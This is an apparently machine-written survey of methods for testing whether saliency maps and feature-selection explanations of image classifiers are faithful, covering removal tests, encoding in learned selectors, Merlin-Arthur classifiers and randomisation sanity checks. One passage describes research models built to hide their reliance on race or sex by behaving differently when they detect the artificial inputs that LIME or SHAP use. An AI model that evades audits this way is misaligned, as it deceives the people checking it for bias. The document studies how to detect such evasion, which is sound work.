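| Adversarial (AIM) | 0.000 | 0.527 | 0.724 |
| Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.535 | 0.800 |
| Zero | −0.001 | 0.763 | 0.762 |

When zeros replace the removed pixels, a random ranking does as much damage under MoRF as Grad-CAM does, so a tester who used only deletion would conclude that Grad-CAM is worthless. The area between the curves does distinguish the two. With the same zeros, Grad-CAM scores 0.555 and the random ranking scores almost zero. Comparing both removal orders cancels much of the damage that any removal would cause, so it is a useful precaution that takes little extra work, whatever the replacement.

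The case for AIM is weaker on images than on the sound recordings and brain signals that Hsieh and colleagues also tested. A random ranking should have an area of 0 between its curves, and on images, replacing pixels with zeros already achieves this. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether MoRF and LeRF rank the explanation methods in the same order. On ImageNet, the two rankings agreed more closely with interpolation than with AIM for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.76 compared with 0.49, 0.55 and 0.61. They caution that the rankings may agree under interpolation because it leaves information in the picture, which is possible but isn't evidence for AIM.

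In the experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues, nearly invisible changes made a network classify a 9 as a seven. A network can therefore respond strongly to changes that have little to do with a digit's shape, and AIM's adversarial values exploit this sensitivity. A large drop in the prediction shows that the network is easy to mislead at those pixels, but it may have relied much less on their original content. Adversarial pictures also differ from the training pictures, even if a person cannot see the difference.

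### Testing on real data only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject all altered inputs. They argue that an explanation's score should not depend on how the model behaves away from real data. Changing the model's output only for inputs that never occur would leave its behaviour on real inputs the same, so it should not change the scores of explanations of that behaviour.

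Their second argument is that many tests are circular. These tests compare the model's response to artificial inputs with the response that the explanation predicts, so the explanation method that minimises the error on exactly those inputs wins by definition. With random noise around the original input and a squared error, the winner is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the responses. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the winner becomes the gradient. If the inputs instead have some features switched to their average value, and are weighted in a certain way, SHAP wins. The map (1/3, 1/3) won the two-pixel test in the same way. On this view, the test only measures whether a method shares the tester's choice of artificial inputs.

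Their alternative, AXE, measures whether the features in an explanation can predict the model's output, without running the model on artificial inputs. For each example, the tester takes the top n features and finds the k real examples most similar on those features alone. If the model gave most of these neighbours the same prediction as the example, the explanation passes for that example. The overall score is the share of examples that pass.

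Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on deceptive models, which based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but switched to a harmless feature when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. In all ten set-ups, AXE rated the correct explanations, which name the protected attribute, above those that name the harmless feature. A test that changes the features an explanation identifies as important failed to do so in three set-ups, and one that changes the features it identifies as unimportant failed in seven.

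These results come from tables of data on credit and crime, in which each column has a fixed meaning. Photographs are harder because the same pixel may show a mouth in one CelebA picture and a cheek in the next, so pictures that agree on a few pixels may have little else in common. MNIST digits would suit the method better because they are centred, but the paper has no results for images.

The reply to Rawal and colleagues is that prediction alone cannot show which features a model relies on, because that is a causal question. A CelebA classifier might use only lip colour, for example. In the photographs, people with lipstick usually wear other make-up too, so eye make-up would predict the classifier's output well, and an explanation that names eye make-up would get a good AXE score. If lipstick and eye make-up always went together, AXE could not distinguish this false explanation from the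 true one. A tester can distinguish them by changing the colour of the lips and leaving the eyes alone, but if the correlation is perfect, this always produces a kind of face that the data do not contain.

The deceptive models show that responses to artificial inputs can mislead, so the objection is strong against conclusions drawn from black squares and noise. It is less convincing against interventions in general, because a photograph with different lipstick is far closer to real data than one with a rectangle over the mouth. How a classifier behaves just outside its data also matters in practice, because CelebA covers only a tiny share of the possible combinations of attributes, and new photographs will often show a combination that is missing.

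## Explanations that reveal the answer through the choice of pixels

Several of the tests above train a new network and measure whether it can predict the class from the pixels an explanation selects. An explanation can pass such a test even if those pixels show no part of the digit, because the choice of pixels can itself convey the class. Researchers call this encoding.

### A code made of ten black pixels

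Suppose an explanation method shows one pixel of each MNIST picture. It runs the classifier, then shows the first pixel in the top row if the prediction is 0, the second if it is 1, and so on up to the tenth for 9. These pixels are in the blank margin and are black in almost every picture, so their values carry no information about the digit.

A tester then trains a second network to recover the classifier's prediction from these selections. The tester gives hidden pixels a special value, such as −1, so that the network can distinguish them from black ones. The network only has to learn which of ten positions goes with which digit to be right every time. If the test is whether the class can be predicted from the selected pixels, this explanation gets a perfect score. But a reader learns from it only that a pixel in the margin is black, which is true of every digit.

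Choosing one of ten positions conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is just enough to identify one of ten classes. Choosing one of the 784 pixels could convey up to 9.6 bits.

A deletion test on the original classifier would catch this explanation, because that classifier never learned the code and overwriting one pixel in the margin hardly changes its prediction. Encoding is a problem for tests that train a new network on the selections and for explanation methods that include such a network.

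### Learned selectors on MNIST

Encoding also arises without anyone designing it. Some explanation methods train a network, called a selector, to choose the important pixels of any picture in a single pass, which is much faster than running the classifier on hundreds of altered copies. Two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, train the selector together with a predictor, a second network that predicts the class from only the selected pixels. The two networks are trained to produce correct predictions from few pixels. INVASE applies a penalty λ for each selected pixel, while L2X sets a fixed limit k.

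*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that this goal favours encoding. If the picture determines the class and there are no more classes than pixels, the best solution under a per-pixel penalty selects at most one pixel per picture. The selector classifies the picture itself and signals the class by the pixel's position. MNIST meets the second condition, with ten classes and 784 pixels. A selector can also signal uncertainty, for example by using one position for "certainly a 7" and another for "probably a 7, perhaps a 9". There are 307,721 ways to select at most two pixels, which is more than enough for such a code.

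Their MNIST experiment used selectors with three hidden layers and predictors with two, each layer having 200 units. For L2X they tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels, and for the other methods a range of penalties. A network given the whole image was 97.8 per cent accurate, and they kept the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5 per cent of that accuracy.

L2X met this condition with a single pixel, from which its predictor classified 96.0 per cent of the test digits correctly. The grey value of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position.

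### Testing selections with EVAL-X

To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an evaluator that cannot learn them. It is a network trained to predict the class from images in which each pixel is visible with probability one half, independently of the image and of the other pixels. The pattern of visible pixels carries no information about the class during training, so the network has to use their values. With unlimited data and perfect training, it would return the true probability of each class given the values of any set of pixels. The tester gives the trained network the pixels that a selector chose and records how accurately it predicts the class.

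The table compares this with the accuracy of each method's own predictor. REAL-X, the paper's proposed method, trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
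| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's score is about what a program would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none. INVASE selected much the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation rather than to encoding the digit in the choice of pixels. A low EVAL-X score is therefore a sign that the selected pixel values are uninformative, but it doesn't show why.

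EVAL-X also has a distribution shift. Each of the 784 pixels is visible half the time in training, so a training picture nearly always has between 350 and 434 visible pixels. A picture with one visible pixel is unlike the pictures EVAL-X was trained on. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, but it could distort comparisons between methods that select different numbers of pixels. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features, against models trained separately for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores and largely preserved the ranking of the methods. This check was on a much smaller problem, since random selections can cover all 2,048 subsets but almost none of the subsets of 784 pixels.

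An EVAL-X network trained on the true digits measures what the selected pixels reveal about the digit. To test an explanation of a classifier, the tester has to train the network on that classifier's outputs instead. Even then, like AXE, it measures how well the selected pixels predict the outputs, not which pixels the classifier uses.

### A definition of encoding

EVAL-X catches selections whose values are uninformative. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave encoding a general definition and found a kind that EVAL-X can reward. Let v be a set of pixels, a the values of those pixels, and y the class. Let E_v equal 1 if the method selects exactly the set v for a given picture, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for explanations that occur with more than zero probability,

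P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is the probability of the class given only the values of the pixels. The left-hand side also takes into account that the method selected those pixels. In the code of ten black pixels, the probability of a 7 given that the eighth pixel is black is about 0.1, the share of 7s in the data, but it rises to 1 given that the method selected that pixel.

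The definition is strict enough that even a map most people would call sensible can encode the answer. For example, a map might select all the ink of a 3 and nothing else. Some 8s contain all of that ink, plus the strokes that close the loops, so the selected values alone fit both digits. But the selection also reveals that the rest of the picture is blank, which rules out an 8. To avoid encoding, the map would also have to include the blank gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

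Puli and colleagues tested the definition on pictures made of four patches. One patch is blue or red, and two others, at the top and bottom, each show a cat or a dog. The top animal determines the label if the colour is blue, and the bottom animal does if it is red. An explanation that shows only the deciding animal encodes, because the animal's position reveals the colour. If the colours and animals are evenly mixed, a picture with a dog at the top has the label "dog" with probability 0.75. Once the viewer learns that the method chose the top patch, the probability rises to 1.

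This explanation leaves out the blue patch, although the label depends on the patch's color. Repainting the patch red could change the label, but nothing in the explanation would lead a viewer to expect that. EVAL-X still gives the explanation a good score because the deciding animal is quite informative on its own.

| Explanation | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and deciding animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
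| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Deciding animal only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch that best supports the predicted class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Position code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Higher is better in every column. EVAL-X scores are average log-probabilities, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a 50/50 prediction scores −0.69. EVAL-X gives the complete explanation the highest score, and Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding explanation can never reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But when explanations are limited to one patch, the complete explanation is ruled out, and two encoding explanations score higher on EVAL-X than the one that always shows the bottom animal.

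REAL-X has the same weakness, because it trains its selector to do well with a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, in every picture it selected the deciding animal and left out the colour. Training the predictor on random selections removed the codes based on position alone, but not this one. In the earlier study by Jethani and colleagues, two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections best of four methods on 50 chest X-rays. Their ranking measures plausibility, and a radiologist cannot see from a selection what information the selector used but left out.

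The method in the row "patch that best supports the predicted class" resembles how people often justify a verdict. It first uses the whole picture to predict "dog", then shows whichever patch looks most like a dog, even if that animal had no influence on the label. A viewer who sees a dog and the label "dog" has no reason to doubt the explanation.

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

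STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v ; y | x_v = a), averaged over explanations

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it measures how much the choice of pixels reveals about the class beyond what their values do. It is zero if and only if the method does not encode. Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20, which pushed the scores of all three encoding explanations below −0.69, the score of a coin toss, while the other two stayed above it.

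A high STRIPE-X score does not make an explanation useful. A method that shows the same black pixel of every picture cannot encode, since its choice never varies, and it scores about as well as a coin toss. Yet with a large α, its STRIPE-X score is higher than that of any explanation that encodes appreciably, including one that shows the deciding animal every time. STRIPE-X is therefore better for screening out encoding than for ranking explanations by quality. It also requires an estimate of how probable each selection is, which is feasible with four patches but much harder with the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible selections of MNIST pixels.

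### A hole in the shape of the digit

In retraining tests such as ROAR, the positions of the removed pixels may be enough to identify the class. Suppose an attribution map selects exactly the ink of a handwritten 7, and a tester overwrites it with the mean grey level of the dataset. The result is a faint grey 7 on a black background. A network retrained on such pictures can recognize the digit from the shape of the overwritten area, so its accuracy stays high and the map wrongly gets a poor score.

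Rong and colleagues separated the information in the hole from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is the information about the class that a retrained network could use, and it largely determines the accuracy measured in the test. The tester wants to measure I(C; x′ | M), the information that the pixel values add once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the information in the mask itself. The last term corrects for the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the altered picture.

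An idealised MNIST with equally common digits, pure black and white pixels and shapes that always identify the digit gives exact values, in bits.

| Altered picture | From the values, I(C; x′ given M) | From the mask, I(C; M) | Correction, I(C; M given x′) | Total, I(x′; C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ink overwritten with grey | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| All ink overwritten with black | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
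| One black pixel kept as a code, the rest marked as hidden | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

In each case, the mask carries all the information about the class. A grey fill makes the mask visible, while a black fill hides it because every altered picture is then completely black. A visible mask makes a good map look bad when the tester removes the top pixels, because accuracy stays up, and it makes a worthless explanation look good when the tester keeps only the top pixels.

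Rong and colleagues also trained a classifier on the masks from CIFAR-10, without any pixel values, and report significant leakage of class information. Anyone running a retraining test can add this check. If the masks alone predict the class well, there is reason to be wary of the test's result. Good predictions from the masks do not prove that the explanation method is unfaithful, since a faithful map of a 7 may well be shaped like a 7.

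ROAD's interpolation makes the mask harder to detect, but the mask usually cannot be hidden completely, because it and the remaining pixels both depend on the class and therefore share some information. Hiding the mask also does not penalise an explanation for omitting the colour patch. Removing only the deciding animal leaves a colour and an irrelevant animal, which together contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives this explanation the same 0.69 as the complete one.

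### Adding a deceptive selector

Another approach is to train the predictor so that a code hidden in the choice of pixels no longer works. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) does this with three programs named after roles in the theory of interactive proofs. That theory studies how a limited verifier can check claims from an untrusted source.

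- **Arthur** is the classifier. It receives only a selected part of a picture and returns a class or "Don't know!".
- **Merlin** is the helpful selector. It chooses pixels that lead Arthur to the correct class.
- **Morgana** is the deceptive selector. It chooses pixels from the same picture that lead Arthur to a wrong class.

Arthur's input does not indicate whether Merlin or Morgana chose the pixels. Suppose Merlin and Arthur used the code of ten black pixels. Given a picture of a 7, Morgana could show the pixel that stands for 3, which is also black, and Arthur would answer "3". Training penalises Arthur for this wrong answer, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to single black pixels. Merlin then has to select something that Morgana cannot find in pictures of other digits, such as part of a stroke that only a 7 has.

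Two error rates on test pictures measure how well this works. The completeness error ε_c is the share of pictures on which Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's selection. The soundness error ε_s is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to give a wrong class. If Arthur answers "Don't know!", this counts towards the completeness error but not the soundness error. Each rate is reported for the class with the higher error.

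Arthur's training loss is a weighted sum of the losses on Merlin's and Morgana's selections, with more than half the weight on Morgana's. Merlin and Morgana can be optimisers, which search for the best pixels in each picture separately, or neural networks that output a selection directly.

Wäldchen and colleagues also trained Arthur and Merlin without Morgana on the digits 1 to 5. Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin could select only a few pixels, but the selected pixels were uninformative, as in L2X. With Morgana included and a soundness error below 5 per cent, their measure of this encoding fell to zero. Arthur's error rate then rose when Merlin could select only a few pixels, as expected if Arthur depended on the values of those pixels.

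### What the two error rates guarantee

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. To find the precision of one selection, collect every picture that has the same values at the same pixels and calculate the share that belong to the same class as the original. A black pixel in the margin has a precision of about 0.5 in a task with two equally common classes. A group of pixels that occurs only in 7s has a precision of 1. With Pr for the average over all pictures, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

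Pr ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α is Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's, counting only pictures that contain one of Merlin's successful selections for a given class. Merlin succeeds when he gets Arthur to name that class in a picture that belongs to it, and Morgana succeeds when she gets Arthur to name it in a picture of the other class. A low α means that Morgana often misses an available deceptive selection, which makes soundness look better than it is.

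The asymmetric feature correlation κ is a property of the dataset. It is large when some group of features is spread thinly over many pictures of one class but concentrated in a few pictures of the other.

The average precision gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's selections carry about the class. For two equally common classes, the bound is 1 − H(Pr) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If both error rates are 5 per cent and κ, α and B are all 1, average precision is at least 0.90, and the selections carry at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. If κ is 10, the lower bounds fall to 0.61 for precision and 0.03 bits for information. If κ is 784, the lower bound on precision is negative, so it is uninformative.

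#### Fish and fruit

An example from the paper shows why κ matters. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture that shows six different fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture that shows all six fish. Merlin selects a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only for the two pictures with six objects, so both error rates are 1/7. But every fish and every fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so each selection has a precision of 0.5 and reveals nothing about the class.

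Here κ is 6, and the formula correctly guarantees a precision of at least 0.36. With the same measured error rates, someone who assumed that κ was 1 would calculate a guarantee of 0.71, which is false.

Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. κ cannot exceed the number of possible selections in one picture, but if any set of pixels is allowed, that number is 2⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both κ and α are moderate constants. They conjecture that even if a dataset contains features like the fish and fruit, Merlin would have great difficulty finding them. The proof also covers only two classes and assumes that every picture has one definite class.

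### Checking the bound on pairs of digits

MNIST is simple enough to measure precision directly and compare it with the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues did this for 2s against 4s and for 6s against 9s, with different limits on how many pixels Merlin could select. For each selection, they searched the dataset for other pictures that contained it. One selection from a 4 appeared in 13 pictures, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16, all 2s.

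The bound was always below the measured precision, which is consistent with moderate values of κ and α. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels but far below it when Merlin could select very few. One reason is that Arthur tended to fail on one of the two digits while still doing well on the other. Because the bound uses the worse of the two completeness errors, it drops sharply even if most selections are precise. Results for very small selections also varied more across ten training runs.

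The bound was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser. In this setup, Merlin had to apply what it had learned from the training pictures, while Morgana could search each test picture directly.

The close agreement for large selections is weaker evidence than it looks. The more pixels a selection contains, the fewer other pictures match it, and a selection that matches only its own picture automatically has a precision of 1. Small selections, which are also the easiest for a person to read, give a better test because they match more pictures, but the bound is loosest for them.

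### Applying the guarantee to an existing classifier

The bound applies to Arthur, a classifier trained on selected pixels with Morgana as an opponent. It cannot certify an attribution map of a network already trained on whole pictures. Such a network has no "Don't know!" option and was not trained on pictures with most pixels hidden, so Morgana would probably find misleading selections easily. High soundness error would then show that the network responds badly to partial pictures, but not whether a given map describes how it uses whole ones.

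A developer could replace the network with a Merlin-Arthur classifier, but the explanations would then describe the new classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues accept that standard classifiers may be easier to train or more accurate. During training, both selectors receive the picture and its correct label. Merlin would need to guess the class of a new, unlabelled picture first, so the measured completeness may overstate accuracy in ordinary use.

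For a classifier built this way, the soundness test can reveal an attempt to hide a reason. Wäldchen and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained on census records to tell men from women using one selected feature. They penalised Merlin for selecting the field that states the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred the sex from the choice. When soundness had to be at least 90 per cent, Merlin either selected the sex field despite the penalty or, under a heavier penalty, avoided it while accuracy fell to 45 per cent. When the researchers restored the fields for marital status and relationship, Merlin and Arthur reached 71 per cent accuracy without selecting sex, mostly by using relationship. The relationship field is itself informative about sex, so using it is not encoding.

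Testers can also use the deceptive selector to check explanations of an existing classifier, by applying it to the second network in a keep-and-retrain test. If showing a different black pixel makes that network answer "3" for a picture of a 7, its high accuracy came from a code in the choice of pixels. The network should be allowed to answer "Don't know!" and trained to do so on misleading selections, because otherwise it must name a digit even when the pixels fit several. The check detects only such codes, so it will miss an explanation that selects informative pixels the original classifier ignores.

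## Comparing explanations of trained and randomised networks

A tester can also change the network instead of the picture. They compute an attribution map, replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, then compute a new map for the same picture and compare the two. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any network, would return the same map both times, so an explanation method that behaves like one should fail this test.

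### The argument for randomising a network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test and a variant that shuffles the training labels.

1. A faithful explanation describes what a particular network relies on, so it depends on that network.
2. The weights store what the network has learned. Random weights erase it, and shuffled labels prevent a network from learning how pictures relate to their true classes.
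3. The trained network and the altered one therefore rely on different things, and a faithful method should give them different maps.
4. If the maps are nearly the same, the method does not explain the trained network.

For a classifier with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the gradient map.

Critics have mainly attacked the third step. Two networks can have completely different weights and still respond to the same part of a picture.

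### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

In the main version of the weight test, called cascading randomisation, the tester randomises the layers one after another, from output to input, and computes a new map after each one. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact.

The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The new network was trained until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On test pictures, this network does no better than guessing.

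They used two networks for MNIST. One had two fully connected hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and classified 98.7 per cent of the test digits correctly. The other was convolutional, meaning that its early layers slide small filters across the picture, and reached 99.2 per cent. They repeated both tests on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. On ImageNet they ran only the weight test, using Inception v3, a large pretrained network that they randomised in 17 stages.

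Four measures compared the maps:

- Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and correlates the ranks.
- The same correlation after removing the signs, so that strongly negative pixels count as important.
- SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the averages, the spread and the pattern of values in small patches of the two maps.
- HOG similarity, which summarises the directions of the edges in each part of a map and correlates the summaries.

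Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs. All four measures were close to 0 for a gradient map compared with random noise.

### Which methods passed

| Method | How it computes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
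| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a reference picture | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and then to the same network with entirely random weights. The two maps of the same X-ray were virtually indistinguishable. When a network was trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's map of a zero still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

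A calculation in the paper suggests why maps from an untrained network can look sensible. The example network slides one 3 by 3 filter across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter results around it are positive. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random.

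The mixed result for gradient × input is easy to reproduce for MNIST. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are pure white, the rest are black, and two networks have unrelated random gradients. Every black pixel has an importance of 0 in both maps because its value is 0. If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the same four fifths of the pixels lowest, so their rank correlation is about 0.98 even though the order of the white pixels is random. If we keep the signs, about half the white pixels rank above the black ones and half below, independently in each map, so the correlation is about 0.

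The choice between these measures can decide whether a correct explanation passes. Gradient × input is perfectly faithful for a linear classifier if removing a pixel means setting it to black. But if the tester ignored the signs, the maps for two random linear classifiers would have a correlation of 0.98, and the method would fail. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves reported the same disagreement between the measures. They were concerned that a person would still see the digit in an untrained network's map and could mistake the map for a real explanation.

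### One object on a black background

Guided backpropagation produces similar maps for trained and randomised networks even when the signs are kept. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend the method by questioning whether the two maps should differ. An MNIST image contains a single object, the digit, which determines the label. A trained network relies on the digit because it has learned to recognise it, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit because everything else is black. A map that highlights the digit could then be right for both networks, so the similarity would not be a fault of the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and centred.

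They restate the test as a question about cause and effect with four variables. T is the task, meaning which pictures occur and which labels go with them. X is the picture, M records whether the network is trained or random, and S is the resulting map. The arrows in their causal graph are:

T → M, T → X, M → S, X → S

The task affects the network, because the trained network learned that task, and it also affects which pictures the tester uses. Causal analysis calls such a shared cause a confounder. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and average the results:

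Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the weights are the probabilities of each task given the picture x. If Λ(x) is not zero, the method depends on the network. The original test covers only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

The graph is a slightly awkward justification for this formula. Both maps are of the same picture, and holding the picture fixed already blocks the path from the task through the picture to the map. The task still affects which trained network is compared, so the criterion makes more sense as an average over tasks than as a correction for confounding. Either way, the practical advice is to include tasks for which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the picture.

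### Missing halves and added shapes

Yona and Greenfeld's first new task was to detect a missing half. They deleted the bottom half of each MNIST picture with probability one half and trained a network to distinguish damaged pictures from intact ones, which it did perfectly. (One of their figure captions describes the missing half as the top.)

An intact digit can occur in both the half-digit task and ordinary MNIST. If the two tasks are equally likely, an intact picture is twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST as from the half-digit task, because the half-digit task damages half of its pictures. The weights in the formula are therefore 2/3 for ordinary MNIST and 1/3 for the half-digit task. For guided backpropagation, the maps of the trained and random networks hardly differ on ordinary MNIST but clearly differ on the half-digit task, so the average is not zero.

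In the second set-up, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or an empty circle at random to some digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Because a network could be that accurate only by using the right object, they knew roughly what each map should highlight. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both methods also gave visibly different maps for a random network.

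They obtained a similar result with pairs of small photographs. Each pair combined an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. They adapted an already trained network to this task until its accuracy was about 0.77. The adapted network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network and of the same network before adaptation highlighted both pictures.

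Yona and Greenfeld compare example maps by eye and cover only two methods. Even so, one clear change in the maps is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) therefore treats a failed test as a result for a particular combination of method, network and task. In her view, a failed test can show that the network's architecture alone can produce maps that look like explanations.

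This does not make guided backpropagation reliable on ordinary MNIST. A trained network might recognise a 7 by its top bar while a random one responds to every stroke, and a faithful method should show this difference. A rank correlation over the whole image can barely detect it, as the figure of 0.98 for random gradients illustrates. A tester could detect it better by comparing the maps only at the pixels that contain ink.

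### Why noisy maps do well

Guided backpropagation does worse than gradients when the tester randomises the network. Binder and colleagues compared this result with a removal test. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each picture with a blurred copy and measured how far the class probability fell. In this test, guided backpropagation did much better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, as did several versions of LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which distributes the class score backwards through the layers according to how much each unit contributed.

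They attribute part of the conflict to the similarity measures. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get one of the best possible scores without ever using the network.

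Noise can also make a method that ignores the weights appear to depend on them. Suppose the method returns an edge map plus fresh random noise with four times the edge map's variance. The edges are identical before and after randomisation, but the correlation between the two explanations is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Gradients of deep networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so their low similarity is due partly to this variation and partly to their dependence on the weights.

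### What survives when the top layers are random

Another problem is that cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above receive no information about it, so a faithful map should give the grass an importance of zero whether the upper layers are trained or random.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong, so the regions that excite those layers most usually continue to dominate. Binder and colleagues prove a result for a single unit whose random weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose the unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, with the strong ones ten times as large. If the strong inputs together push the unit up, the probability that the weak ones push it up at least as much is about 3 per cent.

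Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The LRP map also hardly changed. This was correct because most of the signal bypassed the random layer, so a map that changed more would have scored better on this test but been less faithful.

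This explains high similarity after partial randomisation better than it explains the X-ray example, where every layer was random and so no trained lower layers remained. It also doesn't imply that the removal test gives the correct ranking. Binder and colleagues accept that removal tests are imperfect too. Edges often matter to a classifier, so a map that only traces edges might also score well on these tests. An edge detector would be a useful control, as it was in ROAR.

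Binder and colleagues still accept the original principle that changing a network should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest randomising from the bottom layer up, which removes the strong early signals first.

### Revisions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised tests to address these criticisms. The first, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from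 about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

The second test, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the importance values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy H of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase:

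(H after randomisation − H before) / H before

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered when the network does. They tested ten methods on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and ImageNet. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies), the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best in every setting, and in some a random map ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes/no version of the test.

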